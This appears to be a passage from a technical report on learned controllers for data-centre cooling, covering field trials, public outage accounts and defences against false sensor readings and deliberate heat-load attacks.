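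How a controller chooses its commands affects whether these trials count as evidence for its safety. Google's 2018 system and BCOOLER both checked the predicted results of many possible commands before choosing one. Many newer controllers use a neural network that produces a single command directly. Luo and colleagues avoided that design partly because they found it difficult to make the network's output satisfy all their limits. A developer who uses it would need to add a separate safety filter and test the network and filter together.

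## Live trials of offline learning and on liquid-cooled GPU clusters

In two later sets of trials, learned controllers directly ran data-centre cooling. In China, a neural network trained only on past records ran the air-cooling units in two server rooms. On clusters of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell racks, an agent from the company Phaidra adjusted the coolant distribution units (CDUs). The Chinese trial is much better documented, but only Phaidra's involved liquid-cooled AI racks.

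### Training on records alone

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for two rooms that host a large video-sharing website. The servers draw about 550 kW in room A and 610 kW in room B. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, and the controller sets their fan speeds and water valves every five minutes.

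The researchers had no reliable simulator and couldn't experiment freely in working server rooms, so they trained the controller on about 320,000 readings from 20 months of records in room A and 15 months in room B. PID controllers had run both rooms, and operators had rarely changed the setpoints, so the records contained a narrow range of commands. Training on such records can give a falsely high score to a command that nobody has tried.

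Zhan and colleagues discouraged such commands through the training objective:

training score = weight × predicted long-term reward − (proposed command − recorded command)² − physical inconsistency

If the recorded fan speed was 60%, the controller loses 0.1² = 0.01 points for proposing 50% and 0.3² = 0.09 points, nine times as much, for proposing 30%. The weight determines how readily the controller departs from past operation. A moderate increase in the weight saved more energy.

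### A model that checks its own consistency

The last term in the training score comes from a model of each room's thermal behaviour. The model treats sensors and cooling units as points in a network, with links between nearby sensors and between each unit and the sensors it affects. Because the links are built in, the model doesn't have to learn from the records which unit cools which aisle.

One part of the model predicts how the room will change after a command. Another starts from the later state and predicts the change that would undo it. The two changes should cancel out:

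physical inconsistency = (forward change + reverse change)²

If the forward prediction were a rise of 0.5 °C and the reverse prediction a fall of 0.3 °C, the inconsistency would be (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The real model applies this check to a compressed description of the room rather than to individual temperatures.

Zhan and colleagues base the check on time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Heat flow in a room doesn't have this symmetry, because cold air never heats a hot server. In practice, the check only makes the two predictions agree. This can expose erratic predictions, but both could still give the same wrong temperature. In tests, the check reduced prediction errors on room B's records, and the controller saved more energy with it than without it in a small test room.

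### The limits on site

A breach meant that the air in a cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, rose above 25 °C. The researchers also set a limit for the air leaving each cooling unit. Both limits were penalties in the reward:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

With temperatures in degrees Celsius, the penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. It starts to grow below the limit, so the controller can reduce it by keeping some margin. But it's still a soft constraint, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

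The researchers describe no safety filter between the neural network and the equipment, and no fallback controller. A server on site wrote the commands directly to the cooling units. The main protection was a gradual rollout. The researchers first tested models on records and inspected their commands without applying them. The site's operator then let the chosen model control four units in each room, later six, and finally all of them. PID controllers could make up for some of the learned controller's mistakes while they still ran the other units, but not once the learned controller ran every unit.

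The researchers also smoothed the commands by averaging the network's latest five outputs. If the network's fan-speed output rose from 50% to 80%, the fan would first go to 56% and reach 80% only 20 minutes later. This prevents sudden jumps but slows the response to a real surge in heat.

### What the 2,000 hours included

The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, between January and December 2024 without a recorded breach. By the estimate applied to BCOOLER, a run of that length rules out, with 95% confidence, only breach rates above about one every 28 days. The count covers only air temperature, and the paper reports no chip temperatures or throttling.

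In the longest comparison, the learned controller ran four units in room B for 14 days, and PID control then ran them for another 14. Both kept the cold aisles below 25 °C, so the learned controller matched PID control's safety record in that test. In a shorter comparison it made the cold aisles slightly cooler while using less energy, so it wasn't saving energy by moving closer to the limit.

Savings were largest when the learned controller ran every unit in a room:

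| Units under learned control | Saving in room A | Saving in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% over 21.5 hours | 14% over 21.5 hours |
| 6 | 16% over 143.5 hours | 16% over 143.5 hours |
| All | 21% over 24 hours | 20% over 55 hours |

These percentages are reductions in the ratio of the cooling units' energy to the servers' energy. They leave out the chillers, cooling towers and central pumps. In room A, the ratio fell from 4.32% to 3.40%, which saved about 5 kW in a room with 578 kW of servers. The abstract's claim of a 14–21% saving in "the DC cooling system" therefore applies to a small part of that system.

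The 21% figure also comes from comparing one day in November with an afternoon of PID control in May, when conditions may have been different. A better test is to compare the hours just before and after the learned controller took over in the autumn. Server load, water temperature and pump frequency stayed steady while the energy ratio fell, which is good evidence that the controller caused a saving. Zhan and colleagues present that comparison as a chart, without a percentage. They don't report the chillers' energy use, which matters because the controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further.

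Savings in the Chinese rooms grew as the servers became busier, whereas BCOOLER saved least at high load. The cooling units in those rooms probably still had spare capacity when the servers were busiest, so the controller could choose how to share the work among them.

The trial took place at a single commercial site. Global Data Solutions, which employs several of the paper's authors, helped fund it.

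### Riskier comparisons in a test room

Zhan and colleagues compared their controller with other methods in a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where a failure would matter less. They lowered the limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads.

Two other learned controllers saved energy but broke the limit so often that the researchers called the results unacceptable. One was CQL, a widely used offline method meant to be cautious about commands missing from the records. The new controller never broke the limit and had the best energy efficiency at every load.

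The researchers also multiplied the temperature penalty by 5 and by 10. There were still no breaches, and energy use changed little, so the exact weight didn't seem to matter. But the test room was easier to keep cool than the commercial rooms. A six-hour test in which the limit is easy to meet gives little information about what the controller would do if staying within the limit required much more energy.

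### Acting before the coolant warms

Liquid-cooled training clusters need a much faster response. Phaidra (2026) announced trials of an agent for them with NVIDIA, the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital. Phaidra's chief executive, Jim Gao, led DeepMind's energy team and worked on Google's earlier cooling controllers. The new agent addresses a weakness of PID control, which responds to heat only after it has warmed the coolant:

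1. A training job starts, and the power of thousands of GPUs jumps within seconds.
2. The extra heat warms the cold plates and then the coolant, which carries it back to the CDU.
3. The heat exchanger can't remove all the extra heat until more of the building's water flows through it, so the supply temperature rises.
4. The PID controller measures the rise and opens the valve on the building side. The warm coolant already in the loop still has to pass through the exchanger before the racks receive cooler liquid.

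Phaidra puts the delay at three to five minutes. CDU controllers can adjust a valve within seconds, so most of the delay must come from heat moving through the loop.

Rack power gives warning of a load increase long before supply temperature does. If a 120 kW rack goes from 30% to 70% of full power, its power meter shows the full 48 kW increase almost at once.

Phaidra's agent uses this reading to send new setpoints to the CDU, and the company claims a response within 10 seconds. For example, an agent could briefly lower the supply temperature setpoint so that the valve starts to open before the heat arrives. This is called feed-forward control because it acts on the cause of a disturbance without waiting for an error.

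### What Phaidra reported

The partners compared the agent with PID control on an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models and on CoreWeave's GB200 NVL72 racks. Phaidra reports that the agent reduced overshoot by 75% to 80% compared with carefully tuned PID controllers when load jumped suddenly. *Liquid Cooling Agent*, Phaidra's product page, reports that overshoot fell from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. A 75–80% cut from 5–6 °C would leave 1.0–1.5 °C, so "about 1 °C" is at the favourable end of that range.

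Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) gives different figures for a 100 MW cluster, where overshoot fell from 3–5 °C to less than 0.5 °C, a cut of more than 80%. These figures may come from a separate test, but the post is written as an operator's log, and Phaidra used the same format in 2024 for a journal it called fictional. The figures in the announcement are more reliable.

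The agent had trained in simulation before the live tests. According to Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025), it outperformed the existing controls in a 30–70% load jump straight after this training, and improved further after several hours of learning on the live system. Safety tests run before the live learning may therefore not apply to the agent's later decisions.

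All four companies have an interest in good results. Phaidra sells the agent, and CoreWeave is extending it to the rest of its liquid-cooled sites. NVIDIA sells the racks and includes Phaidra in its DSX design for AI data centres, and Applied Digital operates AI data centres. The announcement omits the length of the tests, the number of load jumps and the worst overshoot.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement required learning. The agent had the rack's power readings, while the PID controllers that Phaidra describes responded only to coolant temperature. A fixed rule that opened the valve in proportion to rack power might have achieved much of the same reduction. Testing the agent against PID control with such a rule would show how much learning added.

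### Bounds, fallback and throttling

In its public accounts of the trials, Phaidra doesn't state how far the agent could move a setpoint, what would take over if it failed, or how often the GPUs throttled. The product page lists preventing throttling as a benefit but gives measured results only for coolant temperature. Each GPU can report thermal slowdowns separately from those with other causes, so the partners could have counted them.

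The missing count matters because reducing overshoot doesn't always reduce throttling. With a 35 °C setpoint and a 45 °C limit, for example, a 6 °C overshoot reaches only 41 °C, so removing it may not affect computing speed.

Phaidra has published more about the protections in its general cooling software. *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) describes permitted ranges for each setpoint, a heartbeat signal and a switch that lets operators take over. The plant returns to its local controls if the connection fails, a sensor drifts or someone has configured a limit incorrectly. Phaidra also says on its platform page that an agent can't make changes the local controls don't allow.

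These protections resemble those in Google's 2018 system, and Phaidra may well have used them in the Grace Blackwell trials. But the 2024 description predates those trials and doesn't show that a CDU's local controls could recover in the middle of a load jump. Returning to local control would also bring back the overshoot on a CDU with the PI or PID control that Vertiv (2025) lists in its CoolChip CDU 100 manual.

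Phaidra's software also lets operators relax the agent's limits as they come to trust it. A few months of stable operation are a reason to trust the agent, but they don't improve the fallback.

### What happens when operators raise the setpoint

Suppose the coolant must stay at or below 45 °C and a jump in load causes an overshoot of 6 °C under PID control. The setpoint can then be no higher than 39 °C. If the agent reduces the overshoot to 1 °C, the operator can raise the setpoint to 44 °C and still stay within the limit, as long as the agent works:

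| Setpoint | Peak with the agent | Peak if PID control returns during a load jump |
|---|---|---|
| 39 °C | 40 °C | 45 °C |
| 41 °C | 42 °C | 47 °C |
| 42 °C | 43 °C | 48 °C |
| 44 °C | 45 °C | 50 °C |

At 39 °C, the agent adds 5 °C of margin, and its failure doesn't cause a breach. If the operator uses all of that margin to run at 44 °C, the same failure takes the coolant 5 °C over the limit. Each degree above 39 °C adds a degree to the possible breach.

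The example assumes that the overshoot under PID control stays the same at the higher setpoint. It could be larger or smaller, depending on the building's water temperature and the valve position, so operators need to measure it at the new setpoint before relying on the calculation.

### The case for warmer coolant

Phaidra promotes higher coolant temperatures as one of the agent's main benefits. Many AI data centres have a fixed electricity supply, so power that the chillers don't use can run more GPUs. NVIDIA makes the same argument about cooling and other overheads.

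A site with a 100 MW supply might use 10 MW for chilled-water cooling. At a saving of 4% per degree, raising the temperature by 5 °C would reduce cooling power by about 18%, or 1.8 MW. If the other 90 MW runs the servers, the saved power could support 2% more computing. Phaidra values the revenue opportunity of a one-gigawatt site at $200 billion, and 2% of that is $4 billion. Its claim that warmer coolant could bring in "billions" a year depends on the $200 billion estimate.

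The gain also depends on climate. NVIDIA notes in its facility guidance that a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. Suppose dry coolers can supply coolant 13 °C warmer than the outdoor air. They can then meet a 39 °C setpoint without chillers until the outdoor air reaches 26 °C, and a 44 °C setpoint until it reaches 31 °C. The higher setpoint therefore saves chiller power only when the outdoor air is above 26 °C.

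The developers could also reply that failures would waste very little computing time. If the load jumps ten times a day and the agent is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about four jumps a year would occur while it was unavailable. If each one halved the site's computing speed for five minutes, the site would lose the equivalent of about nine minutes of computing a year. An extra 2% of capacity would add the equivalent of about 175 hours a year.

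That argument is strong if failures are independent of load jumps and cause only brief throttling, but neither condition is certain. An unusual jump could cause the agent to fail just when the site needs it, and a faulty software update could disable the agents in many halls at once. No public test has shown how GB200 racks behave with coolant at 50 °C. If the chips shut down rather than throttle, a large training job could lose hours of work.

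### Safeguards for a higher setpoint

Operators can recover part of the benefit without relying entirely on the agent. The main options work at different moments:

- **A lower fallback setpoint.** If the agent's heartbeat stops, the CDU returns to 39 °C. This takes time. If the coolant cools by 0.5 °C a minute, it will still be at 41.5 °C after five minutes, and a load jump then could take it to 47.5 °C.
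- **A restriction on new work.** The scheduler holds back large jobs until the coolant has cooled. If a jump of 40 percentage points causes 6 °C of overshoot, and overshoot grows in proportion, a setpoint of 44 °C leaves room for a jump of fewer than 7 points. If a job has already started, the scheduler has to lower the GPUs' power caps instead.
- **A fixed feed-forward rule in the CDU.** The local controller opens the valve in response to rack power, without a learned model. If this limited the overshoot to 3 °C, a setpoint of 42 °C would be safe even without the agent.

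The feed-forward rule protects best against an agent failure during a load jump, because it is already running when the agent stops. It needs a power reading that doesn't pass through the agent's software. The other two options are useful for longer outages.

Whatever the fallback, its measured performance should determine the setpoint:

highest setpoint = coolant limit − largest overshoot under the fallback

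Engineers can measure that overshoot by switching off the agent during a planned load jump, starting from 39 °C. BCOOLER's fallback ran the plant on alternate days, but a CDU's PID control could go unused for a year, so operators need to repeat the test regularly.

An operator who accepts a setpoint above this level should quantify the possible breach and specify which layer will stop it. That layer could be the chips' own throttling, but throttling doesn't immediately return the coolant to its permitted range.

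### Other recent deployments

CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* confirms that the company uses AI agents to manage heat. It also credits direct-to-chip cooling with "zero throttling", but gives no measurements to support this and does not specify any limits on the agents.

Some newer systems advise staff, who still control the equipment. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* reports that Aligned Data Centers has deployed Phaidra Prism. Phaidra's *Products overview* describes Prism as software that explains what has changed in a plant and recommends a response, while the company's separate agents make changes in real time. A person can reject a bad recommendation from Prism before it affects the cooling, but this review is too slow for a load jump that develops in seconds.

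*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses 10-minute readings from the Frontier supercomputer to estimate how much energy small changes in supply temperature and flow would have saved. The software checks that each change keeps the plant within conditions covered by its training data, limits how fast settings may change and lists every proposed action for engineers to review. The savings are estimates, since nobody applied the changes to Frontier. An operator could use a similar list to compare a controller's proposed commands with the site's limits before connecting the controller to a CDU.

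## Cooling failures and false sensor readings

A learned controller depends on the layers beneath it, such as local controls, interlocks and the chips' own protection. Trials rarely test these layers fully, because engineers try to keep the plant well inside its limits. Real outages do test them, and the operators' accounts below show how they behave under stress. None of the accounts mentions a learned controller, so these failures are not evidence against learned control.

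### Sydney, August 2023

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data-centre site in Sydney. The supply voltage dipped briefly, and chillers in several buildings shut down. This timeline, in UTC, combines Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) with Microsoft's final review, which Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages* quotes at length:

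| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | Voltage dips and chillers shut down |
| 08:43 | Five chillers that serve two data halls fail to restart |
| 10:30 | Monitoring software alerts the storage and database teams to failures |
| 11:15 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | Staff begin to shut down the equipment still running in the two halls |
| 12:12 | The chillers are running again |
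| 13:30 | Hall temperatures are back within their limits |
| 15:10 | All equipment has power |
| 22:40 | Most services have recovered |

The last services recovered on 3 September. The quoted review gives no temperatures, so the timeline doesn't show how quickly the halls warmed.

The chillers should have restarted automatically, but they had not sent their pumps the signal to run, according to Microsoft's preliminary findings, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. Thirteen chillers across the site needed a manual restart, so staff went up to the roofs and worked from one building to the next. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the cooling loop was so hot that an interlock blocked the restart, because the heat could damage the chillers.

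The interlock protected the chillers but prolonged the outage. The chillers couldn't start until the water cooled, but the servers kept heating it. The two halls needed at least four of their seven chillers, but five were locked out, leaving two at most.

Staff spent almost three hours trying to restore cooling with servers still on. Some equipment had already shut down automatically as the halls warmed, and staff then turned off the rest remotely. This reduced the heat enough for the water to cool and the chillers to restart, and they were running 38 minutes after the shutdown began. An earlier shutdown would probably have shortened the outage, but it would also have stopped work that could have continued if the chillers had restarted with the servers on.

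### How long operators have to restart a chiller

The heat balance gives a rough estimate of how long staff have before such an interlock blocks a restart:

time available = heat capacity of the water × (restart limit − present temperature) / heat entering the water

Suppose a loop holds 100,000 kg of water, the halls add 5 MW of heat and the pumps keep running. Without chillers, the water warms by 1 °C every 84 seconds. If it starts at 10 °C and the chillers will not restart above 25 °C, staff have about 21 minutes to restart them. If a learned controller has been saving energy by running the loop at 15 °C, they have only 14. An operator should therefore compare the time available with how long a restart takes before allowing a controller to warm the water. Halving the servers' heat would double the time available, which is a reason to slow the servers as soon as the chillers stop.

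The order of restarts matters too. If each manual restart takes five minutes, a team can restart only four chillers in 21 minutes, and the halls served by the others will overheat. Microsoft has since told staff to start with the chillers that serve the heaviest loads. It also updated the software that should have restarted chillers automatically, and raised the night team from three technicians to seven until that work was done. Microsoft believes three would have been enough with the new restart order.

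John Booth, a data-centre consultant quoted by Data Center Dynamics, instead blames a basic design flaw, arguing that backup generators should have kept the cooling running through the voltage dip. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute has seen a similar failure, in which chilled water became too hot for the chillers to restart, so the problem isn't unique to Microsoft.

### Aurora, November 2025

A cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on CME Group's markets for more than 10 hours. CyrusOne attributed the failure to human error, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose.

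The Edge Singapore reports that CME, the data centre's customer, also said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. CyrusOne described its own response as decisive. Both companies had reputations to protect, and the statements quoted in the press include no temperatures or detailed timeline to help outsiders judge between the two accounts.

Spare chillers offer little protection against this kind of failure. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* notes that a fault in shared controls, pipes, power feeds or operating procedures can disable the main and spare equipment together. A learned controller that sends setpoints to every chiller is also a shared control, so one bad update could affect all of them. CyrusOne later said it had added backup cooling, but Reuters reporter Bipasha Dey noted that the agency could not verify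 this. More equipment could give staff extra time, but it wouldn't correct the procedure.

Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) reported that every chiller and water pump at its computing centre stopped when one uninterruptible power supply failed. This is a battery system that should supply power until generators start. Staff shut down computers to reduce the heat. When the laboratory presented its slides on the incident, it didn't yet know why the failure had stopped all the cooling.

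### Two failures in May 2026

On 7 May 2026, cooling failed in one of Amazon Web Services' data centres in Northern Virginia. The status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) give the main times, in Pacific time:

- At 4:20 pm, customers' virtual machines began to fail as equipment lost power. Servers shut down automatically once they exceeded their temperature limits.
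- At 5:06 pm, AWS moved the traffic of most of its services away from the group of data centres that included the affected building.
- By 9:12 pm, AWS had restored power to some of the equipment.
- By 1:50 pm the next day, cooling capacity had returned to its earlier level, 21.5 hours after the failures began.

According to several updates, progress was slower than AWS had expected. AWS brought equipment back gradually as more cooling became available, because restarting every server at once could have overheated the building again.

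The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted that the region had recently gained a lot of AI capacity, but Amazon hadn't said why the cooling failed, so the failure can't be attributed to AI workloads.

On 29 May, a thunderstorm cut the utility supply to several buildings in Microsoft's West US 2 region. According to the early status text in Pingoru's *Azure incident* (2026), some backup generators failed to synchronise under the sudden load, and thermal protection shut down others because the cooling had failed and the surrounding air was getting warmer. Each shutdown left less power for the cooling and everything else. Microsoft then restored power to equipment in stages to avoid tripping the thermal protection again.

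Microsoft published the preliminary review in its *Azure status history* (2026) while it was still investigating and promised a final version with more information, so the details may change.

Each protective device worked for the equipment it was meant to protect, with consequences elsewhere:

| Failure | What the protection did | What it protected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2023 | Blocked chillers from restarting in hot water | Chillers | Two halls stayed short of cooling until their servers were off |
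| Northern Virginia, 2026 | Shut down hot servers | Servers | Customers lost virtual machines and storage |
| West US 2, 2026 | Shut down hot generators | Generators | The site had less backup power |

The effects can also reach well beyond the building. In November 2025, an automatic shutdown took storage offline in part of Microsoft's West Europe region, and services elsewhere that relied on it failed. The Dutch national railway was among the organisations affected, according to w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* (2025).

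These cases don't show how often cooling fails, because operators mainly explain failures that customers notice and seldom report ones that a spare pump or fallback controller handled. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant effects. As of July 2026, it had not listed one for the May failure, which affected a single building. The public record therefore overrepresents cases in which protection failed or caused major disruption.

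### False readings and false setpoints

The operators attributed the outages above to equipment faults, bad weather and human error. An attacker could also cause a cooling failure by falsifying the measurements or targets that the controls use.

*On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) tested two kinds of false temperature reading for 12 hours in a simulated building in Florida's summer weather. One was always 1 °C too high, and the other stayed fixed slightly above the setpoint. Both increased cooling energy above the normal 1,304 kWh.

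A sensor stuck at one reading is potentially worse than one with a constant error. If a sensor always reads 1 °C too high, a controller that aims for 22 °C cools the room to 21 °C and holds it there. If the reading is stuck above the setpoint, a PID controller's accumulated error keeps growing, so it adds cooling until the equipment reaches its maximum. A reading stuck slightly below the setpoint would have the opposite effect and let the room overheat.

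*Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) describes an attack tested on a rig that connects real building equipment to a simulation. The attack falsified a setpoint instead of a sensor reading, raising the supply air target to 35 °C, the highest value the system accepted. Within an hour, the room warmed from about 24 to 27 °C. It took up to three hours to recover after the attack ended.

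A narrower action limit would have blocked this attack. If the building never needs supply air above 18 °C, the local control system can reject a request for 35 °C, whoever sent it. But such a limit can't detect a false reading, because the controller may respond to one with commands that are all within the permitted range.

Neither experiment used a learned controller or AI racks. The effects could be much faster in a liquid-cooled hall.

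A learned controller may also respond less predictably than a PID controller. A false reading can present it with a combination of temperature, flow and power that was not in its training records. Its command may then be wrong by as much as the action limits allow. If the controller keeps learning, false readings can also distort its later decisions. BCOOLER's setpoints, for example, came to depend on a disagreement between two sensors. No known public study has tested manipulated readings on a learned controller in a working data centre, so these are concerns rather than measured effects.

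### Heat loads designed to overwhelm cooling

An attacker can also create real heat without tampering with the sensors. A cloud customer, or someone who has taken over a customer's account, could run demanding workloads when the cooling system has little spare capacity. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021), a review of these attacks, cites a study in which heat from 2% of a site's servers dramatically affected temperatures throughout the site.

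Total heat alone can't explain that. If every server runs at half power and 2% of them go to full power, the site's heat rises by only 2%. The attack must therefore rely on hot spots, where warm air from one server enters its neighbours, or on cooling that is already near its limit. The review identifies power oversubscription as one cause of this vulnerability. An oversubscribed site sells its customers more power than it could supply if they all used their full share at once.

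In a liquid-cooled hall, a jump in one rack's power draw would first affect the racks that share its coolant distribution unit (CDU). Suppose six racks on one CDU draw 36 kW each, and one jumps to 120 kW. The CDU's heat load rises 39%, from 216 to 300 kW, though the change may be tiny for the whole site.

Chip sensors provide only part of the defence. According to the review, they can't monitor temperatures across a server or a hall, and existing methods for detecting unusual temperatures are not effective against these attacks. The most direct defence is to limit the heat by having a scheduler cap how much power each customer's jobs may draw on one CDU and how quickly that power may rise. These caps also protect the site when harmless jobs happen to start together.

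### Why the safety filter fails with the controller

A safety filter can correct a dangerous command only if its measurements show the danger. If the supply sensor it shares with the learned controller reads 3 °C too low, a barrier filter with a limit of 45 °C lets the coolant approach 48 °C. The reading stays below 45 °C, so a fallback that starts at that reading never takes over, and the records show no breach. The filter's calculations are correct, but its guarantee depends on an accurate measurement.

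Adding another filter won't help if it uses the same false reading. A low number of recorded breaches doesn't prove that the plant stayed within its limits either, because the records come from the same faulty sensor. Protecting the plant requires some information that the fault or attacker hasn't changed.

### Adding more sensors

Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but can't show which one is wrong. With three, the filter can use the median. If they read 42, 45 and 45.2 °C, it uses 45 °C, and the low reading has no effect.

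Suppose each sensor reads dangerously low 1% of the time and the faults are independent. The median is too low only when at least two sensors fail together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three sensors each give wrong readings 1% of the time and their faults are independent, the median is wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 34 times less often than a single sensor. But if a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a cause that affects all three, such as a calibration mistake, the median is wrong about 0.12% of the time, which is only about eight times less often than a single sensor. Someone who changes the readings after the building management system (BMS) has collected them can falsify all three at once.

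A more cautious filter checks the highest reading against the upper temperature limit and the lowest against the dew-point limit. It stays safe as long as one sensor is accurate, but a single sensor stuck at 60 °C could trigger an unnecessary shutdown. This method therefore works best when the first response is extra cooling.

### Checking readings against physics

A plausibility check compares a reading with other measurements that are physically related to it. A 120 kW rack should warm water flowing at 2 kg/s by 14.3 °C. If the supply sensor reads 45 °C and the return sensor reads 62.3 °C, the apparent rise is 17.3 °C. A supply sensor that reads 3 °C too low would explain the difference, but so would a return sensor that reads 3 °C too high, or a faulty flow meter that reads 2 kg/s when the real flow is 1.65 kg/s. The safest response is to leave extra margin until someone finds the cause.

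If the flow meter may be wrong by 5% and the power meter by 2%, the expected temperature rise is uncertain by about 1 °C, so the check can't reliably detect a sensor error smaller than that. It also misses an error that shifts the supply and return readings by the same amount, because the difference between them doesn't change.

Chip temperatures can reveal when coolant temperature sensors are all wrong by the same amount. If every chip cooled by a coolant distribution unit (CDU) runs 3 °C hotter than expected for its power and the flow is normal, the coolant is probably 3 °C hotter than the sensors show. A blocked cold plate or defective thermal pad would usually heat only one chip.

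Detecting a frozen sensor requires checking its readings over time, since a temperature that stays exactly the same while rack power triples is suspicious. A test for sudden jumps won't catch slow drift, but a sensor that drifts by 0.1 °C a day will be off by 3 °C after a month.

The checks therefore work best together:

| Fault | Median of three supply sensors | Heat balance | Chip temperatures |
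|---|---|---|---|
| One supply sensor reads 3 °C low | Ignores it | Detects it if the check uses that sensor | Detect it if the check uses that sensor |
| All supply sensors read 3 °C low | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it |
| All supply and return sensors read 3 °C low | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it |
| Someone changes all the readings in the BMS consistently | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it only if they reach the filter by another route |

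### Local limits and the way back

Local hardware limits protect against false readings that pass every software check. For example, a separate temperature switch that cuts the racks' power at 50 °C would stop the coolant from getting much hotter, even if the controller, filter and BMS all had the same false reading. It wouldn't enforce the 45 °C limit, because it has to be set some way above normal operating temperatures to avoid false trips.

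A protective system that software can reprogram is also open to attack. Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident*, an opinion article, recounts a 2017 case at an industrial plant that used Triconex safety controllers. After an unexplained shutdown, the manufacturer examined the safety modules and found no fault, so the plant restarted. Malware was still on the computer that engineers used to program the controllers, and it was found only after another shutdown in August. A switch that must be adjusted by hand can't be changed over the network.

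Local limits also need a recovery plan, as the Sydney outage showed. For each interlock, engineers should find out what would prevent a restart and whether the plant could clear that condition while the servers were running. If not, the operator needs to decide in advance which servers to slow or shut down, and at what water temperature. Booth recommends that whole-site tests include chiller failure and the recovery procedure. Where a learned controller sets the water temperature, the test should start from the warmest setting it may choose, since that leaves the least time to restart the chillers.
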